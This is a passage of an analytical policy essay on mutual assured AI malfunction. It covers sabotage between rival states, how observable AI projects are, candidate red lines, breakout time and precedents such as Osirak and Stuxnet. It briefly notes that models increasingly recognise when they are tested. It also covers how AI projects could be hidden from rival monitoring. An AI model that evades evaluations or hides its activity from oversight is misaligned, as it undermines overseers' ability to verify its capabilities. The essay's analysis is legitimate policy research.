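Both arguments are much weaker if a recursion would make a small lead grow as fast as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether it would. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests that AI is already accelerating AI research, but a doubling is far less than the tenfold acceleration that MAIM's supporters imagine. Even a gradual shift could lead to war if B's leaders expected a sudden one.

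### Whether sabotage replaces war or adds to it

A state loses much less by attempting sabotage than by going to war, so it will be tempted to use sabotage much more often. In the example above, suppose B loses only 0.05 by attempting sabotage. If it works, A doesn't pull ahead, and B keeps half of the stake in the second period. Even if A has given B everything in the first period, B gains from sabotage whenever the chance of success is above 10%, whereas it needed a 60% chance of winning before it would go to war.

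B therefore has a commitment problem of its own. It can accept A's concessions, promise to leave the project alone, and sabotage it anyway. If A expects this, it has less reason to make concessions and more reason to hide its project.

But sabotage can also replace war. If sabotage has an 80% chance of working and A has handed over the whole first-period stake, B can expect 1 + 0.4 − 0.05, or 1.35, from sabotage. B could expect only 1.2 from an attack with a 70% chance of winning, so it chooses sabotage. If sabotage has less than a 50% chance of working, B still prefers war.

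Whether the option of sabotage makes war less likely depends on how often sabotage leads to war. Suppose that 20 of 100 crises would end in war if sabotage were impossible, and that if it is possible, states use it in 80 of the 100 and never attack directly. The expected number of wars is then eight if each act of sabotage has a 10% chance of causing one, and 24 if the chance is 30%.

MAIM's defenders can also answer the commitment problem directly. In the example, B attacks because it will have no leverage later. If A's project stays open to sabotage, B keeps some leverage, and A has a lasting reason to treat B well. Suppose this is worth 0.3 to B in the second period. Peace is then worth up to 1.3, which is more than the 1.2 from attacking. On this view, B doesn't need to trust A's promises, because it can still threaten A's project.

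This reply is strong as long as A remains vulnerable to sabotage. If superintelligence would let A protect itself, as Rehman and colleagues expect, B loses its leverage once the project succeeds. B must then use that leverage beforehand, which is the original problem again. MAIM can remove the commitment problem only if it stops A from finishing the project, or if A's AI remains vulnerable to sabotage even after it becomes very powerful.

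RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite solution, which is to make sabotage less likely to work. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI systems, prepare society for disruption, learn as much as possible about China's progress, and keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes greater resilience to deter a war over AI.

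In the worked example, hardening could lower B's chance of winning a war from 70% to 50%, which would make a bargain possible. But hardening takes time, and B might attack before it was finished. Hardening would also leave B with little protection if A reached superintelligence first. Mazarr can accept that risk because he doubts that any country could suddenly dominate the rest. Someone who expects a rapid recursion probably couldn't accept it.

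His plan also has an internal tension, because if both countries followed it, each would hide its own projects while trying to learn about the other's. Mazarr admits that promises alone won't be enough when the two countries trust each other so little. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation.

### Deterrence compared with an open race

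In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to a race, but they are much less confident about deterrence than MAIM's supporters are.

The paper begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which a side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. It then lowers the payoff when both race to 1, because of the danger of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, partly because a rival could steal or sabotage the leader's AI and partly because the leader could lose control of it. The possibility of sabotage therefore makes racing less attractive even if nobody has announced a policy of deterrence.

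With these payoffs, racing is no longer better than restraint if the rival holds back, only equally good, but it is still better if the rival races. So the payoffs alone don't give a cautious government a reason to hold back. The paper looks to deterrence and cooperation to make a rival less likely to race.

It identifies escalation as the main drawback of deterrence. MAIM can restrain leaders on both sides only if they believe their projects are in real danger. Nuclear planners have long worried that in any crisis someone "doesn't get the word". Under MAIM, that person might be a minister who approves a training run without knowing that it crosses a rival's red line.

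*Against racing to AGI* also argues that deterrence probably can't last. Sabotage can hold back projects that need huge data centres, but researchers would go on improving chips and algorithms elsewhere. Eventually a smaller or more scattered project could build a model more capable than any that exists today. If the rivals had done nothing to reduce their threats by then, they could well end up in a military confrontation, according to the paper. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections will have made the standoff more stable before then.

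The standoff might make AI more dangerous. States would want AI systems that could outwit a powerful adversary, and training for that could encourage the systems to seek power. But states would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so the paper leaves open how much deterrence would add to the danger. Slower development would also give researchers more time for alignment, which could outweigh the harm.

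An open race carries military risks too. AI could help a state find its rival's nuclear submarines, or leave commanders less time to decide whether a warning was real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell whether deterrence or a race is more likely to end in nuclear war, and think it is unclear in most circumstances whether states should pursue deterrence. They think the case for deterrence is best when there is strong evidence that a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, is close. But a government that waited for such evidence would start making threats when its rival had the least time to respond and the most to gain from ignoring them.

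## Whether rivals can see each other's projects and know where the line is

A threat of sabotage can restrain a rival only if each side can tell roughly what the other is building and both know what would provoke an attack. During the Cold War, the superpowers could count each other's missile silos from space, but a rival's progress in AI is much harder to judge. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute lists this problem, which it calls "threshold observability", among the most obvious differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

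### What a rival can observe

Large data centres are the easiest thing for a rival to see. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, work out how much harder a site is to detect as it gets smaller. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 needs cooling equipment that could pass for a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

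Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on a single open study, in which a program that sorts satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

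Whether a hidden site matters depends on how much computing power a dangerous project needs. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international limits on training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ operations would keep 100,000 chips busy for over nine months, and a rival would probably notice the site. A run of 10²⁴ would take 1,000 chips about a month, and a rival might easily miss it.

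Electricity records can show a heavy load that hardly changes between day and night, which is typical of a data centre. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories have similar loads. A foreign government would also normally need the power company's help to see the records. Confirming that a site is a data centre still doesn't show whether it is serving customers or training a new model.

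Chip purchases set an upper limit on what a rival can train. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. These chips are probably scattered among many owners, but together they would be more than enough for any of the training runs above.

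Counting a rival's chips tells a government little about how well the rival uses them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that intelligence agencies should therefore also track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data.

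The movements of researchers can reveal a government's priorities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, few enough for a rival to notice if many of them moved to a government laboratory. A sudden drop in publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov suspected an American atomic bomb project because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Such signs show that a project exists, but not how close it is to success.

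Published models are the most direct evidence of capability, because a rival can test them. But they show only the minimum a developer can do, since it may be keeping a stronger model in-house. Arnold says China's open-weight models make its progress easier to follow, but he thinks its laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones.

Only someone with inside access can see unpublished test results, future plans and what the chips are doing. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find secret projects. A data centre also depends on many people who aren't AI researchers, such as hardware suppliers and cooling technicians, and Scher and colleagues point out that interviews with them could reveal an undeclared site.

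But inside information may be false, because a government that fears sabotage has reason to make its project look less advanced than it is. Even full access to accurate company documents would still leave a spy unsure what a new model can do, because developers themselves struggle to predict this, as Abecassis notes.

### Progress that leaves few traces

Better algorithms let a developer get more from the same chips, and much of the research on them needs few chips. Scher cites a study by his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

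The later stages of this research are easier to detect. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so developers have to test the promising ones on more chips. A secret laboratory could develop new methods almost unseen, but it would have more trouble finding out in secret which ones would improve a leading model.

AI-run research would remove some of the remaining signs of a project. At present a project needs both computing power and human experts, and rivals may notice when those experts change jobs, stop publishing or talk about their work. Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at research, a project will need only the computing power.

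An AI project might not need new buildings. Suppose a company moves half its chips from answering customers' questions to AI research. The site would look the same in satellite images and draw much the same power. Customers might notice slower service or tighter limits on use, but a chip shortage or a rise in demand could cause the same thing. In a post quoted by MIRI, Hendrycks predicts that a recursion would be "discernible". A recursion may well need an enormous data centre, but a rival that can see the data centre still has to find out what it is used for.

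Some people also worry about data centres on the seabed. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build them on the scale needed to train a leading model, and researchers had not seriously studied how easy they would be to detect.

### Four possible red lines

A useful red line has to be visible to the rival, mark the real danger, and be clear enough to announce in advance. None of the main candidates does all three well:

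| Red line | Can a rival see it? | Does it mark the real danger? | Can a state define it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above a certain size | Usually, if the limit is high | Roughly, and less well as methods improve | Yes, as a number |
| A dangerous capability found in tests | Only with access to the model | Well for that capability, if the tests are good | Yes, if both sides accept the same test |
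| Fully automated AI research | Poorly without inside information | Well, if this is the route to superintelligence | Partly, because automation is gradual |
| A bid for military dominance | Perhaps only when it is nearly complete | Very well, since this is what rivals fear | Poorly, because it depends on intentions |

A limit on the size of training runs is the easiest line to state and monitor, but it would have to fall over time. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years, so a project that now needs 100,000 chips for nine months would need only 1,000 for a month. Setting the limit at 10²⁴ now would avoid this problem, but it would also forbid training models like many that companies already sell.

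A capability test measures the danger more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of critical capabilities, which Abecassis cites, includes highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology. A state could say, for example, that no model may succeed in more than one in ten attempts to break into a certain kind of network. But Scher points out that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer can also improve a finished model with further training or better tools, so a model could pass the test and cross the line two months later without another large training run.

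Hendrycks prefers to draw the line at automated AI research, though it is hard to say when a project has crossed it. A rival could announce that it would not tolerate a score of 90% on Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads, but it would have to trust Anthropic's own ratings, and another developer might count the work differently. If the line is research with no people involved, a company could keep a few employees to approve the AI's decisions and claim that it had not crossed the line.

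Rivals most fear a bid for military dominance, but a model that designs medicines may also be able to design weapons, so its owner's purpose is hard to prove. A state that waited to see the weapons would probably act too late.

A state could use several lines together and respond differently to each. It might respond to a very large training run only by demanding an explanation, since many such runs are harmless. Good evidence of a recursion would justify a much stronger response. The first line could then be less exact, but the state would still need some way to find out what happens after the training run.

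### False alarms and missed projects

Poor visibility can lead a state to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Arnold gives an example of each. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory was using a powerful new model design.

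Both errors happened in Iraq. Before the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors visited the country's declared nuclear sites and missed a large secret weapons programme. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, partly because they believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but found no stockpiles. The earlier failure had probably made analysts more willing to believe that Iraq was hiding weapons.

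When dangerous projects are rare, even warning signs that seem accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a state watches 1,000 large data centres, ten of which house a dangerous project, and its warning signs flag 90% of the dangerous centres and 5% of the harmless ones. It will get nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct.

The state could wait for a spy to confirm each alarm. If the spy confirms 80% of the dangerous projects and mistakenly confirms 5% of the harmless ones, that leaves about seven dangerous projects and two or three harmless ones. About 74% of the confirmed alarms are correct, but the state now misses three dangerous projects instead of one. It also may not have time to wait if a recursion has begun.

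If a frightened government thinks that missing a dangerous project would be ten times as bad as carrying out an attack, and expects the attack to succeed, it does better to attack after the first alarm than to wait. About 85% of its attacks would then hit harmless data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race, not on MAIM, but a government that has already prepared an attack can act on a false alarm more quickly. Better information is the best remedy. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms from 5% to 0.5%, the state in the example would get about five false alarms instead of 50 and would still catch nine of the ten dangerous projects. So the owner of a harmless data centre has a good reason to let a rival inspect it, as long as the inspection doesn't also help the rival steal from it.

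### When good security blinds a rival

A rival may learn much of what it knows through the same security weaknesses that thieves exploit. Suppose state B has broken into the network of A's leading developer and reads its test results every week. After criminals try to steal a model, the developer moves its training to computers with no outside connection. B can still see the data centre from space, but it no longer knows what the new models can do. Anthropic's restricted clusters for its most sensitive models may be a similar security measure.

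B also has to ask why the developer isolated its computers. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer is preparing a recursion. Suppose also that a developer preparing one would isolate its computers 90% of the time, and one that only feared theft would do so 40% of the time. Seeing the isolation should then raise B's estimate to 20%. A sensible precaution against theft can therefore make B more suspicious, while leaving it less able to check the project or to sabotage it without force.

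A threat of sabotage therefore depends on the level of security that Barnett and Scher describe, which keeps out criminals and terrorists but not rival states. They leave open whether AI projects will have it.

Such a level may exist, because states are much more capable attackers than criminals. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* describes protecting an AI project from ordinary cybercriminals as difficult, and protecting it from a state as extremely difficult. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites estimates from people in the intelligence community that the Chinese state directly employs more than 100,000 hackers. A developer might therefore be able to keep out most criminals but not China.

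The first argument that no such level of security exists is that some attackers fall between these two groups. North Korea's state hackers steal money on a large scale, and security weak enough for China to get through might not stop them either. The United States would hardly accept North Korea having its best models so that China could monitor those models.

Criminals are also getting better tools, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A developer therefore has to keep improving its security to keep criminals out. States will get better at hacking too, but they may not always be able to see into the developer's projects. The developer also can't measure its security precisely enough to stop at the point where it blocks criminals but not states, because it doesn't know which flaws either has found.

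Even if only the intended rival got in, it might steal as well as watch. Arnold warns of a "fine line" between spying to follow a rival's progress and stealing secrets to win the race. A rival that can read a developer's test results may also be able to copy its algorithms or its model, and the model would then be only as safe as the rival's own security.

These arguments make it doubtful that a developer could find the right level of security and stay there. They are weaker if rivals can see a project without its security being poor. A developer could secure its model weights and still let inspectors count its chips and check how they are used. A rival could then monitor the project without being able to steal the weights. But a threat of sabotage also requires a way to carry it out, which inspections would not provide.

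### What a state can reveal alone and what needs an agreement

A state can observe a good deal without permission, through satellites, trade records and spies. It can also make its own projects easier to observe without waiting for its rival to do the same. Other kinds of openness need at least the rival's consent:

| Measure | What the rival would learn | Can one state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
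| Publish the location and power capacity of large data centres | Where the declared chips are, which satellites can partly confirm | Yes |
| Announce large training runs and publish test results | Roughly what declared models can do | Yes |
| Protect and reward whistleblowers | That a secret project exists, if an insider speaks out | Yes |
| Allow surveillance flights | Details of buildings and cooling equipment | Yes, over its own territory, but flights over both countries need an agreement |
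| Let foreign inspectors into data centres | What the chips are doing | It can invite them, but lasting mutual access needs an agreement |
| Keep a shared register of AI chips | Whether any known chips have gone missing | No |

Whistleblower protection is the most useful measure that a state can take alone against secret projects. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But a government that promised to protect anyone who exposed its own secret AI project would be giving up control over some of its most valuable military secrets, so its rival would have reason to doubt the promise.

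Publishing the locations of data centres is easier, but it also gives a rival a list of targets, and the rival can't tell whether the list is complete. A state could declare 20 data centres, open all of them to visitors, and run its dangerous project at another site it hadn't declared.

Arms control treaties offer ways to look for undeclared sites. From SALT I to New START, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other national means each used to monitor compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The other state has no right to refuse, but according to Scher no member has ever used this power. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, members could fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and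 Russia in 2021, so even a working arrangement can end when relations get worse.

Inspectors inside a data centre might learn commercial or military secrets. An AI system could avoid this by reading a developer's code and reporting only whether the code broke the rules. Scher points out that both sides would need to know that the system had checked all the relevant code, and that nobody could trick it into overlooking a violation. He considers several such methods promising, but those for checking how chips are used still need a lot of research.

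A register of chips would be easier to build because few companies can make the most advanced ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The United States and its allies could track many new chips from the factory to the data centre without China's help, but not the chips made in China, which DeepSeek is starting to use.

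Such a register would also not reveal chips that are already hidden. But if both sides tracked every new chip, they would have to search only for the old ones. Barnett and Scher therefore see an advantage in starting early, because someone may later have to find each chip sold before the register exists.

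## Whether sabotage buys enough time and can be repeated

Even a state that can see its rival's project clearly has to stop it in time, which Barnett and Scher consider a key challenge for any standoff based on sabotage. The state must detect a dangerous project, decide what to do and act within its rival's breakout time, the time the rival needs to reach a forbidden capability in secret.

Governments have long made the same comparison for nuclear weapons. PBS (2011) reported an American estimate that Iran's Natanz plant could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about a year. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, thought Iran could do it in six months with preparation. Inspectors were very likely to notice within two months that Iran was diverting uranium, so other governments would have had at least four to ten months to decide and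 act.

That was the time available if Iran used a plant that inspectors knew about. American officials called this a "break out" and distinguished it from a "sneak out" at a secret plant, according to The Washington Post (2011). Barnett and Scher define AI breakout as secret, so it is more like a sneak out.

In an example with invented numbers, a project needs 12 months to reach a forbidden capability if people do the research. Its rival needs three months to detect the project, two to decide what to do and one to act, for a total of six.

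| Who does the research | Breakout time | Time to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 months | 6 months | Six months to spare |
| People, with AI doubling their speed | 6 months | 6 months | No time to spare |
| AI, at ten times the speed | About 5 weeks | 6 months | Nearly five months too late |

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A project that kept that speed-up all the way to the forbidden capability would fall in the second row. In the third row, better spying alone would not be enough, because a state that detected the project on its first day would still need three months to decide and act. If it had decided and prepared its methods beforehand, so that it could act within two weeks, it would have about three weeks to detect the project. Barnett and Scher worry that governments are too slow to have such methods ready.

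They also suspect that AI able to automate research could make breakout very short even with limited computing power. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months, but MIRI's essay on MAIM notes that others think it could happen too fast for any response. Barnett and Scher list the length of AI breakout among questions that still need research, so the real figures could be far from those in the table.

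### Whether sabotage keeps working

One timely attack is enough only if the project never recovers. If the attack only delays the project, the state will have to act again, and the target will have learned from the first attack.

Suppose the first act of sabotage costs a project six months and each later one costs it half as much as the one before. The delays are then 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum never exceeds 12 months, however many times the state tries. The total is very different if sabotage loses its effect more slowly or not at all:

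| Effect of each act compared with the last | Delay after 3 acts | Delay after 10 acts | Most it can ever reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 months | Almost 12 months | 12 months |
| 80% | About 15 months | About 27 months | 30 months |
| 100% | 18 months | 60 months | No limit |

The state also has to detect each fresh start and respond to it. If this takes six months every time, each attack has to set the project back six months to keep it from advancing. If an attack sets it back only three months, the project still makes a net three months of progress each time.

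Twelve months might be long enough to negotiate a register of chips, but scientists would need longer to learn how to build superintelligence safely, which Barnett and Scher think could take decades.

They suggest that repeated sabotage may eventually stop working altogether, because each side improves its defences and uses up its existing methods of attack. Attackers can develop new methods too, and nobody knows which side would improve faster. But AI developers have several ways to recover, and some become more effective after the first attack.

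Backups limit the damage from corrupting a training run. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining, so they would probably notice the damage and go back to the last good copy. They would lose only the work done since that copy, so the attack would gain about as much time as they took to notice it, whether that was a week or two months.

Destroying the data centre that trained a model doesn't destroy the finished model if a copy exists elsewhere. The owner would still need many chips to run thousands of copies as researchers, but it would not have to repeat the training. Sabotage therefore gains the most time before training ends, but that is also when a rival knows least about what the model will be able to do.

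The reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay says stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft could remove the fear of domination, but the owner would still have its model, so two projects could then lose control of it.

A developer can also spread its computing power over many sites. Different organisations may run different kinds of chips for the project, so one cyberattack is unlikely to reach them all before someone cuts the power. Losing 11% of its chips would lengthen a nine-month training run by only about a month. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a developer that has already lost one large site has good reason to accept the difficulty.

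Underground data centres are slow to build, so a rival that forces a project underground gains some time during construction. After that, the rival may be able to attack only with very powerful weapons or through insiders. The commenter who defended MAIM suggests that states that value stability could agree to keep their computing power in a few places.

Repeated sabotage kept working in at least one case. During the Second World War, the Allies attacked a plant in Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, bombing set production back by only a few months. But when Germany tried to move its heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them. Germany depended on one source of a scarce material, in an occupied country where local people helped the Allies. The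 nearest equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips, but the United States and China both depend on much of the same supply, so an attacker would also harm itself.

### Osirak

Israel tried covert sabotage before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In April 1979, its agents damaged the reactor cores with explosives at a French plant, but France and Iraq went ahead with the project. On June 7, 1981, in an attack that took less than two minutes, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the larger of the two reactors at the site before it had begun to operate.

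Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid on the Osiraq reactor had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that it caused no substantial delay, because the reactor would not have given Iraq a bomb quickly.

Israel estimated that the reactor could have made about 8 kg of plutonium a year, France 4, Iraq itself 2 and the CIA 1. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kg, so at those rates the material for one bomb would have taken between about eight months and five years to make. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years was more likely.

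These figures assume that nobody would have stopped Iraq, but Reiter thinks France would have. French technicians were at the reactor all the time, and Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to make enough plutonium for one weapon. Iraq would also have used noticeably more fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off.

Iraq responded to the raid by building a larger programme in secret. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but also forced it to take a slower technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024) adds that Iraq carefully concealed its new facilities, which helps explain why inspectors missed the programme before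 the 1991 Gulf War.

Reiter, by contrast, describes a weapons effort that began before the raid. Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb in 1979. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the order had produced little, and the University of Southern California's Dornsife college quotes Braut-Hegghammer calling the early effort "both directionless and disorganized".

The raid destroyed its target completely, but the time it gained depends on what Iraq would have done otherwise. If Israel was right about the plutonium and the inspections had failed, the raid may have gained most of a decade. If the reactor would have needed ten years or more, Iraq came close to a bomb at least as soon as it would have without the raid.

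### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a cyberattack widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Natanz. It destroyed about 1,000 of almost 9,000, according to a report by the Institute for Science and International Security quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*.

The American government estimated that its cyber campaign had delayed Iran's progress towards a weapon by a year and a half to two years, though others thought this was too high. According to the Institute's report, as quoted by the Iran Times, the attack slowed the growth of the plant but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium, which Iran would have needed to enrich further for a bomb. Both assessments could be partly right, since Iran might have installed many more centrifuges without the attack.

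In an earlier assessment, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, the Institute for Science and International Security said that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge, but may have achieved a smaller aim "at least for a while".

Iran shut down many of its centrifuges for months, which probably prevented further damage, and production then recovered. By the summer of 2010, copies of the program had spread outside Natanz and security researchers were studying it. A method is unlikely to work as well a second time once the target and its experts have examined it.

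Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, concludes from the case that cyberattacks are harder to carry out, and easier to defend against, than most people assume. He also thinks cyberattacks give strong states slightly more power over weak ones. That is discouraging for MAIM, which requires each side to be able to sabotage a rival about as strong as itself.

Still, even a modest delay can help a government that has a plan for using it. According to the Washington Post's column, the delays gave Western governments longer to respond to any Iranian attempt to build a bomb. They used some of the following years for sanctions and negotiations, and reached a deal with Iran in 2015.

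### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* estimates that the strikes probably destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 working centrifuges. The strikes also destroyed Iran's only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges need, and Israel killed between 11 and 20 nuclear scientists.

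Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would take nine months to a year, a gain of roughly six months. According to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, the estimate had not changed by spring 2026, after two months of a new war against Iran. That war was aimed mostly at conventional forces, and many of the remaining nuclear targets were too deep to destroy.

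The gain is modest mainly because Iran probably still has about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Much of it seems to be trapped under the ruins of the Isfahan site. Nearly 4,000 centrifuges that weren't running during the strikes may also be usable.

The White House says the strikes "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, but there are more careful arguments that the official estimate is too low. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, says that killing so many scientists has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that Iran could no longer protect a rush to a bomb because it has lost much of its air defence.

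Iran has done little visible rebuilding. Rafael Grossi, head of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair the damaged facilities (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). Satellite images reported by CNN do show repairs at the Parchin site and at Pickaxe Mountain, but none at Natanz, Fordow or Isfahan (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*).

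A target can adapt to sabotage. After earlier sabotage at Natanz, Iran began building Pickaxe Mountain, a deep underground site nearby, and Israeli intelligence believes Iran has since moved thousands of centrifuges there, JNS reports. Yossi Kuperwasser, a retired Israeli general, told JNS that the tunnels protect against bombs but that "sabotage can also happen 100 meters underground".

Iran has also become much harder to monitor. By November 2026, inspectors had been able to visit only one site since the strikes, Iran's only operating nuclear power station. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025, the day before the bombing began. They don't know exactly where the plant is or what condition it is in (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*).

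Slower detection could cancel out the time gained. If detecting a rush to a bomb took other governments one month before the strikes and takes seven now, the six months added to Iran's breakout time give them no extra time to respond. American agencies say they are highly confident they would notice any attempt to retrieve the uranium at Isfahan, so the increase in detection time may be smaller. It would be larger if Iran had already moved some of the uranium elsewhere.

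Iran would need an estimated nine months to a year to build a bomb once it decided to. Seventeen months after the strikes, it had no known bomb. It may have held back because it feared another attack, in which case the threat gained more time than the damage did. Or it may not have decided to build one, as it had not before the strikes. But Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* reports that Iranian hardliners are increasingly calling for a bomb, so the attacks may also have made a decision to build one more likely.

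### Where AI differs from nuclear programmes

A collapsed tunnel can trap uranium, but the owner of a finished AI model can copy its files to another city within hours. Iran and Iraq also had far less money than the United States or China, and neither had a large civilian industry using the same equipment. An AI company could replace lost chips with ones it had been using to serve customers.

A 2010 post on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about nuclear policy, explains why some programmes survive bombing better than others. A reactor concentrates billions of dollars of hard-to-replace equipment in one place. An enrichment programme consists of thousands of interchangeable machines that a country can run almost anywhere, so "you can bomb an enrichment facility, but you can't bomb an enrichment program". A leading AI data centre is like a reactor in that it is expensive and needs a great deal of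 power in one place, but its chips are interchangeable, like the machines in an enrichment programme. Sabotage will gain less time if developers learn to manage without very large sites.

It is also harder to predict how soon a damaged AI project would recover. Analysts can calculate roughly how fast a given number of centrifuges enriches uranium, but nobody can make a similar calculation for AI research, especially once AI systems do much of it.

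In one respect, a short delay may achieve more against an AI program than it did against Iran's nuclear program. Iran was not racing a close rival to a bomb, so a six-month delay changed little. If state A leads state B in AI by seven months, a six-month delay cuts its lead to one month. But a 12-month delay would put B five months ahead, giving A the same reason to sabotage B. Sabotage by one side alone mostly changes who is winning, and it reduces the danger from superintelligence only if the new leader also slows down or is sabotaged in turn.

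### How to lengthen breakout time

The 2015 deal with Iran lengthened breakout time without an attack. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and gave up most of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that it would then need about a year to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months. That was a larger gain than the 2025 strikes produced, although the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Inspections also increased under the deal, whereas they decreased after the strikes. But the gain depended on the deal, which the United States left in 2018, and Iran later expanded its programme again.

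Dismantling AI chips, as Barnett and Scher suggest, could have a similar effect. By the earlier figures, a forbidden training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about a month on a million H100-equivalents and more than nine months on 100,000. A rival that needs six months to respond would have time to stop only the slower run.

That gain would shrink as algorithms improved. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, breakout would take about three months after one year, instead of nine. To keep it at nine months, the state would have to cut its stock to about 33,000. Closing chip factories would help more in the long run, since a state can buy or move chips quickly but needs years to build a factory.

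A ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines would keep projects easier to find and reach, so the other side would need less time to respond, but it would not slow research.

If AI systems can already automate research, limits on chips may not be enough, and states might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. Barnett and Scher expect the deletion to be hard to verify, because one hidden copy would undo it. The researchers would also remember how they had built the system, so one that took nine months to develop might take only five to rebuild.

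A state acting alone can mostly lengthen its own breakout time, which reassures its rival but does not protect the state itself:

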